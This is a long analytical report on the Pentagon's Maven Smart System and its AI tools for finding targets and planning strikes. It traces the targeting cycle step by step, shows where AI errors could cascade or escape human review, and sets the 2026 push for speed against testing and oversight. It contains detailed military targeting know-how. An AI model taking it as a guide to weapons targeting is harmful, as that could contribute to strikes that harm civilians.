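# AI in Pentagon targeting and battle planning: fielding, safety assurance, oversight and arms control

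## The targeting process, Project Maven and who is responsible

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) software to sift intelligence, propose targets, match weapons to them and help plan strikes. Its main platform for this is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the data company Palantir builds for the Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon). MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 MSS was in use at all the combatant commands, the headquarters that each run US operations in a region or in a field such as transport. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits MSS with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in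 the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

The software is used within a targeting process that long predates it, and most of the human decisions now in dispute are part of that process.

### How a target becomes a strike

Targeting, in US doctrine, means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment or an organisation, and the response need not be a bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divide the work into a cycle of six phases:

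1. The commander of the joint force sets objectives, priorities and limits, and decides whether anyone else may approve targets on the commander's behalf.
2. Staff develop targets. They take an enemy system such as air defence, break it down into airfields and radar sites, and work down to individual targets and their critical parts. They check each one against intelligence, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that say when forces may use force.
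3. Specialists work out which weapon or other means would have the wanted effect and in what quantity. They also estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians and property.
4. The commander approves, changes or rejects a ranked list of targets, and planners assign forces to them.
5. Units plan and fly (or sail, or fire) the missions, and confirm that each target still matters and is where the file puts it.
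6. Analysts assess the results, which shape the next round.

The phases overlap in practice. Alongside the target lists, staff keep a no-strike list of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the conflict.

This process suits targets that planners know about in advance. For targets that appear or change too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, the military uses a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* notes that this is colloquially called the "kill chain". For example, a drone or radar picks up what might be a mobile missile launcher (find). Other sensors establish what it is and exactly where it is (fix), then keep it in view (track). Staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war,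 estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get approval (target). A crew receives the order and attacks (engage), and sensors show the result (assess). If the sensors lose the launcher, the team may have to fix or even find it again.

The U.S. Air Force says the fourth step can take the longest because it has so many requirements to satisfy, and its doctrine recommends running steps in parallel to save time. Much of the time that could be saved by shortening the kill chain is in this step, which also contains most of the legal and safety checks.

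Time pressure also affected the evidence behind strikes well before MSS. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of rigour in both kinds of targeting, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target. They count such a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it.

### Who approves a strike

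Who approves a strike depends on the type of operation and the expected harm to civilians. In planned operations, the joint force commander approves the ranked target list or delegates that power, with a military lawyer advising. Only that commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, which can divert aircraft and sensors from other work. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a threshold for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Where civilians may die, the 2018 manual also forbids making the decision solely by a mechanical or numerical process, or on casualty estimates alone. That rule bears directly on software that scores or ranks strikes.

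In fast-moving cases, U.S. Air Force doctrine places authority with whichever command post has the best information about the situation and direct communication with the people operating the weapon. An air commander who holds authority over time-sensitive targets may delegate it to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of the centre's combat operations division. Sometimes the aircrew receive it, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon.

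Commanders also change the thresholds during a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* describes one such change in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The head of US Central Command had decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike, but the coalition then let the task force commander or his deputy decide. Human approval of a strike can therefore mean that a general weighed a prepared file, or that an officer had a few minutes and a live video feed.

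### Decision support and autonomous weapons

MSS is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person makes. It can flag a possible target and rank the aircraft available to hit it, but a user chooses the aircraft and orders the strike.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries its own warhead, is a common example. Its operators launch it towards an area without choosing a particular radar to attack, and it searches there for radar signals and dives onto a radar that it detects.

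The distinction matters because the best-known rules and negotiations on military AI concern autonomy in weapon systems. These are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the talks between states in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A tool that only advises falls largely outside both, however many strikes it informs. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply in either case.

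Public discussion often blurs the two. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official complained that people who watched a Pentagon demonstration of MSS concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. The official said this was false, but that the video made it easy to believe.

But the line could move, as a former senior official explained in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The official described a platform that comes up with targets and hands them to people for review as fundamentally different from one through which the military does its targeting directly. The second kind would still be decision support as long as a person gave the order, but the handover might disappear, and with it a point at which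 someone looks at the target afresh.

### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven started in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. The military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, a former Maven lead who now heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. He said the first aim was for software to point them to what deserved a look.

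Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's involvement in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

CSIS distinguishes Maven from MSS, though news reports often treat the names as synonyms. Maven is the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects in imagery. MSS is the platform that gathers the models' output together with many other data feeds and displays it all to users. A wrong label on a map could therefore start in a model, a data feed or the platform, and different organisations have been responsible for each.

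That became more complicated in 2022, when the Pentagon split the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office leads AI adoption across the department, paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that handle text. The Intelligence and Security office kept certain duties. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that the CDAO's share of the move was being held up by a stopgap budget, because Congress had not funded it. In 2023 NGA's part became a program of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget.

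On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to consolidate MSS under the CDAO. His memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, makes MSS its own program of record. It contains almost two dozen instructions and sets a deadline of the end of September 2026.

### Who builds, buys, tests, uses and oversees

The memo redistributes several jobs, as the accounts by CSIS and DefenseScoop show.

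| Job | After the 2022 split | Under the March 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Building the MSS platform | Palantir | Palantir |
| Producing computer-vision models | NGA | No announced change |
| Running and supporting MSS | NGA and the CDAO | The CDAO's MSS Program Office |
| Buying it | The CDAO pays for licences | Contracts move to an existing Army agreement |
| Authorising it to operate on DOD networks | NGA | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |

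The users are the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, other parts of the department, the intelligence agencies and some NATO allies. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and extrapolates to about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

It is harder to tell from the memo who is responsible for testing. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but this promise about future testing is not evidence of past results. Programme offices normally test the systems they manage. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, exists to judge major systems independently of the people who buy them.

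The CDAO had itself recently moved within the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office back to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under its Chief Information Officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered that the CDAO be created as its successor and report directly to her, to give it more weight. Feinberg ended that arrangement on 14 August 2025 and put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a post Emil Michael now holds.

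Feinberg's stated reasons were faster delivery and a tighter link between research and operational use. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once answered to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this reduced its influence. Congress later required by law that its director report directly to the Secretary.

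Events have not borne Shanahan out, at least for MSS. The deputy secretary took up the system personally seven months later, and the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system for managing strikes. The more serious question now seems to be independence, because Michael supervises the office that promotes AI, leads the department's Responsible AI work (its name for making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy) and runs MSS. His directorate is also to become the authorising official, which accepts the security risk of operating the system. NGA, which is outside the CDAO's chain of command, previously made that decision.

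There is a reasonable case for the change, because when three organisations share a system, each can blame the others. Feinberg promises "clear lines of accountability" in his memo. A former senior official who criticised the Pentagon's secrecy about MSS still favoured a single manager for the military's wider command network, because accountability "seems to have been missing". But an official responsible for rapid delivery has less reason to withhold authorisation. In the memo, Feinberg tells Research and Engineering to adjust the timetable if a transition task would harm delivery of MSS to the forces. Another former official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, but gave no example.

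Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, and inspectors general oversee the programme from outside. Inspectors general work within a department or agency but also report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could order a GAO study of whether the CDAO's place in the hierarchy affects how safely AI is fielded. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an agency that was reorganising and moving premises in the months before it received the order to hand over MSS. After the handover, more of the work of examining the system will presumably shift from NGA's inspector general to the inspector general for the whole department.

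### Safety assurance, oversight and arms control

People who ask whether military AI is "under control" may mean any of three checks. Suppose a vision model tends to mistake buses for missile launchers at dusk.

Safety assurance is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system does what its users require within stated limits. Here it would mean measuring how often the model makes the mistake in different lighting and against different backgrounds, and telling commanders when to distrust it. Engineers, testers and the programme office do most of this work.

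People who do not run the programme oversee it. They do not need to be able to measure the model's error themselves, but they ask whether anyone measured it, whether the commanders who relied on the model received the result, and who decided to keep using the model.

Arms-control restraint is a limit that states accept on which weapons they develop or how they use them, such as a ban on attacking vehicles without a person's approval. It can rule out even a weapon that works perfectly. It is also the only one of these checks meant to bind other countries, since an American test standard doesn't bind China or Russia.

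Success in testing, oversight or arms control does not ensure success in the other two. A well-tested system can still do something that states ought to prohibit, and a treaty does not establish whether a model works in fog. Because the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, the safeguards on MSS are for now almost entirely testing and oversight, and outsiders can judge neither without information from the Pentagon. When DefenseScoop asked whether the 2026 handover might disrupt commands that were using MSS in current operations, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security.

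## Where AI enters the work, from finding a target to planning a strike

Most of what the public knows about the MSS workflow comes from demonstrations. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed the system at a Palantir conference. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party transcript of his talk, lists what appeared on the screen. A demonstration shows which steps MSS contains and their order, but it is poor evidence of how well each step works in a war. The design makes the errors described below possible, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often they happen.

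### One notional target, step by step

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher stands beside a warehouse, on a road that farm vehicles also use.

MSS first puts sensor and unit reports about the area onto one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven. MSS data include satellite intelligence on possible targets, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts, at different levels of classification (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Marines now also file their situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

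At this stage, the software combines feeds into one picture, and the user chooses which layers to display. A three-hour-old report of a launcher could appear beside live video as if both were current. Two feeds may repeat the same report, making one mistaken sighting look like two. A user who has switched off a layer will not see the information in it.

Next, a computer-vision model scans the video and draws a yellow box around what it classifies as a launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The models learn from examples that people have labelled. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in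 Ukraine. Some models compare images of the same place over time, which helps analysts infer what is going on there, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

The model draws each box before any person makes a decision about it. It can box a farm truck by mistake or miss a launcher, and a miss is harder to catch. An analyst who looks at the boxes can reject a false one, but nobody reviews a vehicle without a box unless someone is also watching the raw video, which is the work the Pentagon bought the software to reduce.

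The analyst then confirms, corrects or rejects the label. CSIS notes that people remain responsible for this step and that MSS makes it quick. But the analyst is checking only whether the object is a launcher, which doesn't rule out a decoy or a family in the warehouse. The analyst may also be looking at the same blurred image that caused the model's error, which would make the review a weaker check than it seems.

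Stanley turned the confirmed detection into a target record with three clicks ("Left click, right click, left click"). The record then appears on a target board, where columns show whether a target is in deliberate or dynamic targeting, in execution or complete. A person decides whether to nominate the target. Before MSS, Stanley said, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Copying coordinates that many times invites mistakes, so removing the copying improves safety as well as speed. The risk at this step is that the record omits uncertainty about the detection. "Probably a launcher, seen 40 minutes ago" can become "launcher" in a list, and public accounts don't make clear whether the model's confidence and the age of the sighting stay visible on the record.

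MSS then ranks the available forces by how well they suit the target. In the demonstration, the user could adjust the ranking criteria, which Flecto lists as weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions. CSIS also lists distance. The top match would have reached the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The user then picks an option. Outdated fuel data could produce a bad choice. A subtler problem is that the ranking doesn't assess whether the target should be struck. A strong match means that the aircraft suits the job, but a hurried user could easily take it as a reason to strike.

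The listed criteria don't include expected harm to civilians. Doctrine requires staff to estimate that harm, and they may do so elsewhere in the workflow. But a ranking by speed and fuel would not place an aircraft higher for carrying a smaller bomb.

An authorized person orders the strike from the same platform. That person sees a tidy record, but its label, position and proposed weapon may all depend on one detection. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that AI errors can cascade until a system misidentifies civilians as targets and overlooks real threats, even with people in the loop. The person approving the strike is the last who can stop an earlier mistake, and is probably the furthest removed from the original image.

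Finally, sensors show the effect of the strike. Flecto's list ends with a target more than 95 percent destroyed and no collateral damage. A person then decides whether to strike again. This assessment measures damage to the object that was hit, so if the "launcher" was a farm truck, the board could still show a destroyed target. If engineers later used such records to train or grade their models, they would reinforce the same mistake.

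### Why the Pentagon joined the steps together

Stanley's explanation for this design is that better object recognition had not sped up decisions much. Project Maven had fielded computer-vision models widely, on the theory that giving soldiers AI would be enough. In Scarlet Dragon, a later series of exercises with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the operations centre ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides and could not absorb the models' detections. His team concluded that the workflow was the bottleneck.

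He now recommends asking nine questions before deploying AI, beginning with what the decision is and how people make it today. Another is how far the tool reduces human input. None is directly about how often the tool is wrong, although "How are you measuring success?" could cover that.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of imagery from the satellite company Maxar, according to a Maxar estimate reported by CSIS. The volume keeps growing. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who heads NGA, says she expects the data her agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Without software, much of this material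 would go unseen, including images that might show a civilian near a target.

Connecting systems also spreads their output further. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven detections as an input to several other platforms. This makes an accurate detection more useful, but one model's error could also appear on several platforms and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

The standard course for MSS operators will last eight hours, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army, 2026). That may be enough time to learn the interface, but it seems very little for learning when the models tend to fail.

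### What large language models add

A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write drafts in ordinary language. MSS connects to LLMs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

The simplest use is letting an analyst type a request, such as one for all reported launcher movements near a town, instead of building a search by hand. Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed lists a tool, Maven Threads, for working with documents that users upload. Another part of MSS uses an LLM-powered policy library to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Delays in sharing can hold up a joint operation.

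Sean Batir, formerly the chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that LLMs can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. For example, the launcher might return to the same warehouse every third night. He said LLMs could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, which are alternative plans for a commander to choose from.

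Palantir showed a version of this in a 2023 demonstration. An analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of a plan forward through the same interface. The scenario was hypothetical and illustrated functions that Palantir planned to build. In a March 2026 blog post, the company gave examples closer to MSS as it now exists. In one, detections from drone sensors went into MSS and then to an agent, which suggested next steps.

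An agent here is software that uses an LLM to carry out a task in several steps, often by calling other tools. Maven Agent Studio gives users interactive assistants that draw on their organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets them build LLM-powered functions without writing code. This lets a targeting cell solve its own problems quickly, but an officer may end up relying on a tool that a colleague built last week. It isn't publicly known what testing such a tool must pass before others in the cell use it.

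An LLM's errors are harder to catch than those of computer vision. When computer vision draws a yellow box around an object, the analyst can look at the same pixels and disagree. But a paragraph saying that an enemy unit is preparing to fire may combine 40 reports with the model's own inference, and to check it the analyst would have to go back through the reports. An LLM can also invent a detail or leave out the one report that contradicts the rest, and its prose reads just as smoothly when it does. If its input consists of computer-vision detections, their errors carry over into its output, and a pattern based on false detections would look like a real one.

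CSIS reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude had powered the LLM functions of MSS, although President Trump had ordered federal agencies to move away from it within six months. Palantir says its software can run many models. Replacing one model with another may be technically easy and still change the answers, so an assistant that users had learned to trust with one model would need to be checked again with the next.

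### Agents and planning tools still in development

The Pentagon wants AI agents to do more of the planning. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up seven priority projects, and Tom's Hardware summarises one of them, Agent Network, as concerning AI-driven execution of the kill chain. In May 2026, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that US Indo-Pacific Command co-led the project. He reported no results from it and didn't say whether "execution" meant drafting orders for a person to sign, carrying out steps without a person, or something in between. He also described an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with US European Command, aimed at better decisions and more automation, as a next step after the two offices had built shared digital environments.

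The same testimony contains a much larger number, more than 60,000 agents that the Pentagon has deployed, but those run on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, which has over 1.2 million users and is separate from MSS. Stanley's examples include searching the U.S. Code to meet legislative requirements, so the figure is not a count of agents that plan strikes. Another of his examples comes close to targeting. Some of the agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of static manuals, and a wrong answer could reach someone deciding whether a strike is lawful.

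Outside Maven, the Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge in March 2025 and gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Thunderforge is meant to use AI agents and simulations to help Indo-Pacific Command and European Command draft and compare plans for whole campaigns. Indo-Pacific Command is also working on a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which deals with supplies and risk.

ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is extending MSS to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, and that Stanley said the Iran war had shown the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. A plan that relies on missiles the military no longer has will fail, however well staff chose the targets. Stanley testified that European Command has already turned MSS into a command system that is to replace its older shared map of operations.

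The public evidence for these functions is uneven:

| Function | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing objects, keeping the target board, ranking aircraft, ordering the strike | Stanley's demonstration; officials' statements about Iran, in Terrill | Demonstrated; officials report that forces used MSS to identify and strike targets |
| Processing text in bulk | Officials' figure of about 6 million pages a day, in Terrill | Reported in use |
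| Questions about documents, user-built assistants | Palantir documentation, in CSIS | Offered in MSS; extent of use unknown |
| LLM-drafted courses of action | Palantir's 2023 demonstration and Batir's account, in CSIS | Demonstrated; use in real strikes unconfirmed |
| Agent Network | Stanley's testimony | Under way; no published results |
| Agentic Warfighting | Stanley's testimony | In development |
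| Thunderforge | The Defense Innovation Unit's 2025 announcement | Prototype contract; operational use unconfirmed |

CSIS also cites press reports that US forces used Claude through MSS in the Iran war. Those reports make it likely that LLMs did some of the work, but CSIS does not say which of these functions they performed in actual strikes.

### Where the productivity claims come from

Officials and commentators often repeat a few figures about what MSS can do, and most of those figures come from one speaker or one exercise series.

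In the best-known claim, about 20 people using MSS in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024 reportedly matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes this assessment from an August 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It is the most careful of the claims, because it specifies the exercise and what it is being compared with. But it compares an exercise with a war, and in an exercise the organisers decide what there is to find and a mistaken nomination kills nobody.

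The 20 people also depend on others elsewhere who label the images and build the models. Hvylya's *From seabed to space*, which retells parts of Manson's book, reports that NGA spent hundreds of millions on labelling alone. The saving in the targeting cell may still be enormous, but it is less than a hundredfold if we count those people.

The claim of 1,000 recommendations an hour is less well sourced. Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, attributes it to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA director at the Palantir conference in March 2026. Whitworth no longer held that post, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community, Department of War Welcome LTG Michele Bredenkamp* (2025) had announced his successor the previous November. Stanley did speak at the conference, but the transcript of his talk contains no hourly rate. The number had already appeared in August 2024, when Defense News reported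 that the system might allow small Army teams to examine 1,000 targets an hour. Until someone publishes a test, it is best to treat the figure as an ambition rather than a measurement.

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs then made it another five times faster. The review *Point, click, destroy* reports that the United States could then identify and hit 5,000 targets in a day, which implies about 1,000 a day before LLMs and 100 before computer vision. The roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran match the pre-LLM figure, even though MSS already had an LLM by then. The official could still be right, since the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a military can hit, but no public record shows the United States identifying and hitting 5,000 targets in a day.

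Stanley's figures for the time saved are hard to reconcile. He testified that MSS and its companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but in the same testimony he said that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region had gone from weeks to hours. In his March talk he had said only that a process that once took hours now took much less. All three could be true if they refer to different parts of the targeting cycle, but he never specified the start and end points he was using. He also said MSS had over 50,000 users, well short of the 80,000 that CSIS extrapolated from Palantir's claims about growth.

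These numbers count data sources, targets, users or hours, but none measures how many targets the software and analysts identified correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of nominations are wrong. A cell that handles 100 a day would then make 5 mistakes a day, and one that handles 1,000 would make 50. To make no more mistakes than the slower cell, the faster one would need an error rate of 0.5 percent.

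AI could also make targeting more accurate. If analysts really spent 97 percent of their time collecting data, software that takes over the collecting could leave them far more time to examine each target. That extra time could make true CSIS's conclusion that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But CSIS gives no error rates, and a commander can use the saved hours to handle more targets instead of checking each one more closely. Nearly all the achievements that officials advertise involve handling more targets. Stanley told Congress that "the question now is not whether it works", then discussed how to extend it to more than three million users. The Brennan Center, however, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI in general remain untested.

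### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

Several accounts of Maven include a forecast that by June 2026 it would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. Michael Hirsh gave that date in Politico in September 2025. Tom's Hardware repeated the forecast in March 2026 and attributed it to Whitworth.

The quoted words come from a speech Whitworth gave in Washington on 3 June 2025, when he still ran NGA. Freedberg (2025) covered it in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. By then the agency was circulating AI-generated products, some of them at the highest levels of government, and had adopted a standard label for them, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said that "no human hands" took part in producing or sending out that template. He was describing something NGA had already done, but Tom's Hardware attaches the remark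 to the 2026 forecast.

The practice therefore began at least a year before its forecast start date. The forecast may have confused June 2025 with June 2026. Or Whitworth may have set a separate target for products sent through Maven, though *‘No human hands’* mentions none. Later accounts confirm that the practice continued. Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, also drawing on Manson, reports that by the time Whitworth retired in November 2025, NGA had approved two AI models for use in targeting and machine-generated products were part of its output. No known announcement marks a new stage in June 2026. In May 2026, Bredenkamp emphasised teams of people and machines when she spoke about her plans for an "AI first" agency, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

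Whitworth explained that the "machine-generated" label includes a matrix, which indicates whether a machine analysed the image or only sent out the product. Automatic distribution is a much smaller step than automatic analysis. Hvylya goes further than Whitworth did, describing AI as the writer of analysis that shaped American policy. Whitworth said that in targeting, warning of attacks and safety of navigation, it may be that "a human needs to double check" a model's output.

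It is less certain who does that checking. In the workflow that Stanley demonstrated, an analyst validates the detection before it becomes a target. If no analyst has touched a product, the person who receives it is the first who can question it. Whitworth said that he wanted commanders to see the label so that they could assess the product and ask questions, but they can do that only if the label includes enough information. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the template or the full wording, so it is not publicly known whether the label includes the model's error rate.

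## Deciding how fast to field, and on whose terms

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The six-page strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in his name is mainly about speed. It covers how soon new models should reach the troops, who may set aside the rules that delay them, and what suppliers must agree to. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memos on AI, data and innovation issued that day.

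### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should work.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles and support decisions, from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain |
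| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster and better simulation of war against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A playbook for building and deploying agents that do office work |

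Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The intended users had to demonstrate a first version within six months. MSS is not one of the seven projects, and Hegseth does not mention it in the unclassified text, but his rules on models, approvals and contracts apply to the whole department.

Under one of those rules, Hegseth tells the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the military can have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also makes the ability to deliver that quickly a primary criterion for buying models. A programme could keep an older model without breaking the rule, but a supplier that updates slowly would find it harder to win a contract.

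Hegseth also lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate. They include obstacles in data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also in test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a system needs to run on military networks). He wants more reciprocity, where one part of the department accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the review. Any office that refuses to share data with the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days.

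To deal with remaining obstacles, the strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Many of the Pentagon's rules on AI are internal directives, so the board could apparently waive them. Under secretary Emil Michael sets up the board. His directorate runs MSS and is to authorise it, so he also has a role in exempting the system from rules.

The board cannot waive statutory requirements. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's framework for programme managers, discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, and a manager has to satisfy both.

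The measures of success also favour speed. The CDAO is to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the tools and how the tools affect missions. The department will base future funding mainly on usage and effect on missions. If a team spends three extra weeks finding out how often a vision model mistakes buses for launchers, its deployment figures get worse, and it receives credit for the finding only if the CDAO counts error rates as part of the effect on missions.

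Finally, Hegseth tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's rules for how its product may be used. He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that clause, a supplier can no longer use the contract to forbid lawful uses.

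This instruction appears under a heading about "clarifying" Responsible AI, and Hegseth adds that all existing AI policy guidance must align with his memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the memo contains nothing on the ethical use of AI. It argues that the new clause requires a use of AI to meet only the legal standard for force in general. However, Hegseth did not rescind the department's earlier commitments on human control, and Defense One expects confusion if commanders interpret them differently.

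### The argument over speed

Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Michael likewise said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The worry is that an opponent who finds and strikes targets faster will win before a slower force can respond. Defense One criticizes the strategy but agrees that Russia and China are speeding up their own adoption of AI.

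There is also a safety argument for speed, which critics tend to overlook. If a new vision model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, every month of paperwork keeps the worse model in use a month longer. Cameron Stanley made a general version of this argument at a conference in September 2026. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him as calling the way the department has always worked "the most risky course of action". He said it could take 18 months to get from a first public call for proposals to an authorisation to operate, and his office was looking for ways to save time at every step.

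Hegseth also expects the military to learn by using the tools. He wants operators to have them early, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. MSS is some evidence that this works. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises, told DefenseScoop that Maven had become "unbelievably successful because it has very little structure". She doubted it would have grown as it did if the Pentagon had made it a program of record earlier.

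But Probasco also said that the lack of structure left users without formal training and short of computing power, because the armed services do not take responsibility for either until a system becomes a program of record. The Pentagon was using MSS in a war before this support was in place.

The main objection is that some of the steps Hegseth calls blockers are there to catch errors. Having a second office repeat a finished security review probably adds little, but testing a vision model on images taken at dusk may be the only time anyone measures how it performs in that light. Hegseth treats both as blockers and gives the board the same power over them, except where a statute protects a step. He had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office the year before.

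Learning through use also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a regulation can check the summary against the regulation. In targeting, the feedback can be misleading, because a strike on a farm truck will look like a success if the board lists the truck as a destroyed launcher. The method is therefore likely to work well for office tools and supply planning, but less well for finding targets, where an error can kill people and still go unrecorded.

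Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. He gives no estimate of either risk, and the balance surely differs between a budgeting tool and a system that nominates targets. The arguments for speed are good reasons to shorten the waits between checks, run checks in parallel and stop duplicating them, but much weaker reasons to drop a check that nobody else performs.

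### The pace in figures

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 applied the same approach to MSS, the main targeting platform, and made it a program of record. That status puts MSS in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this was as permanent as a program could be in the department.

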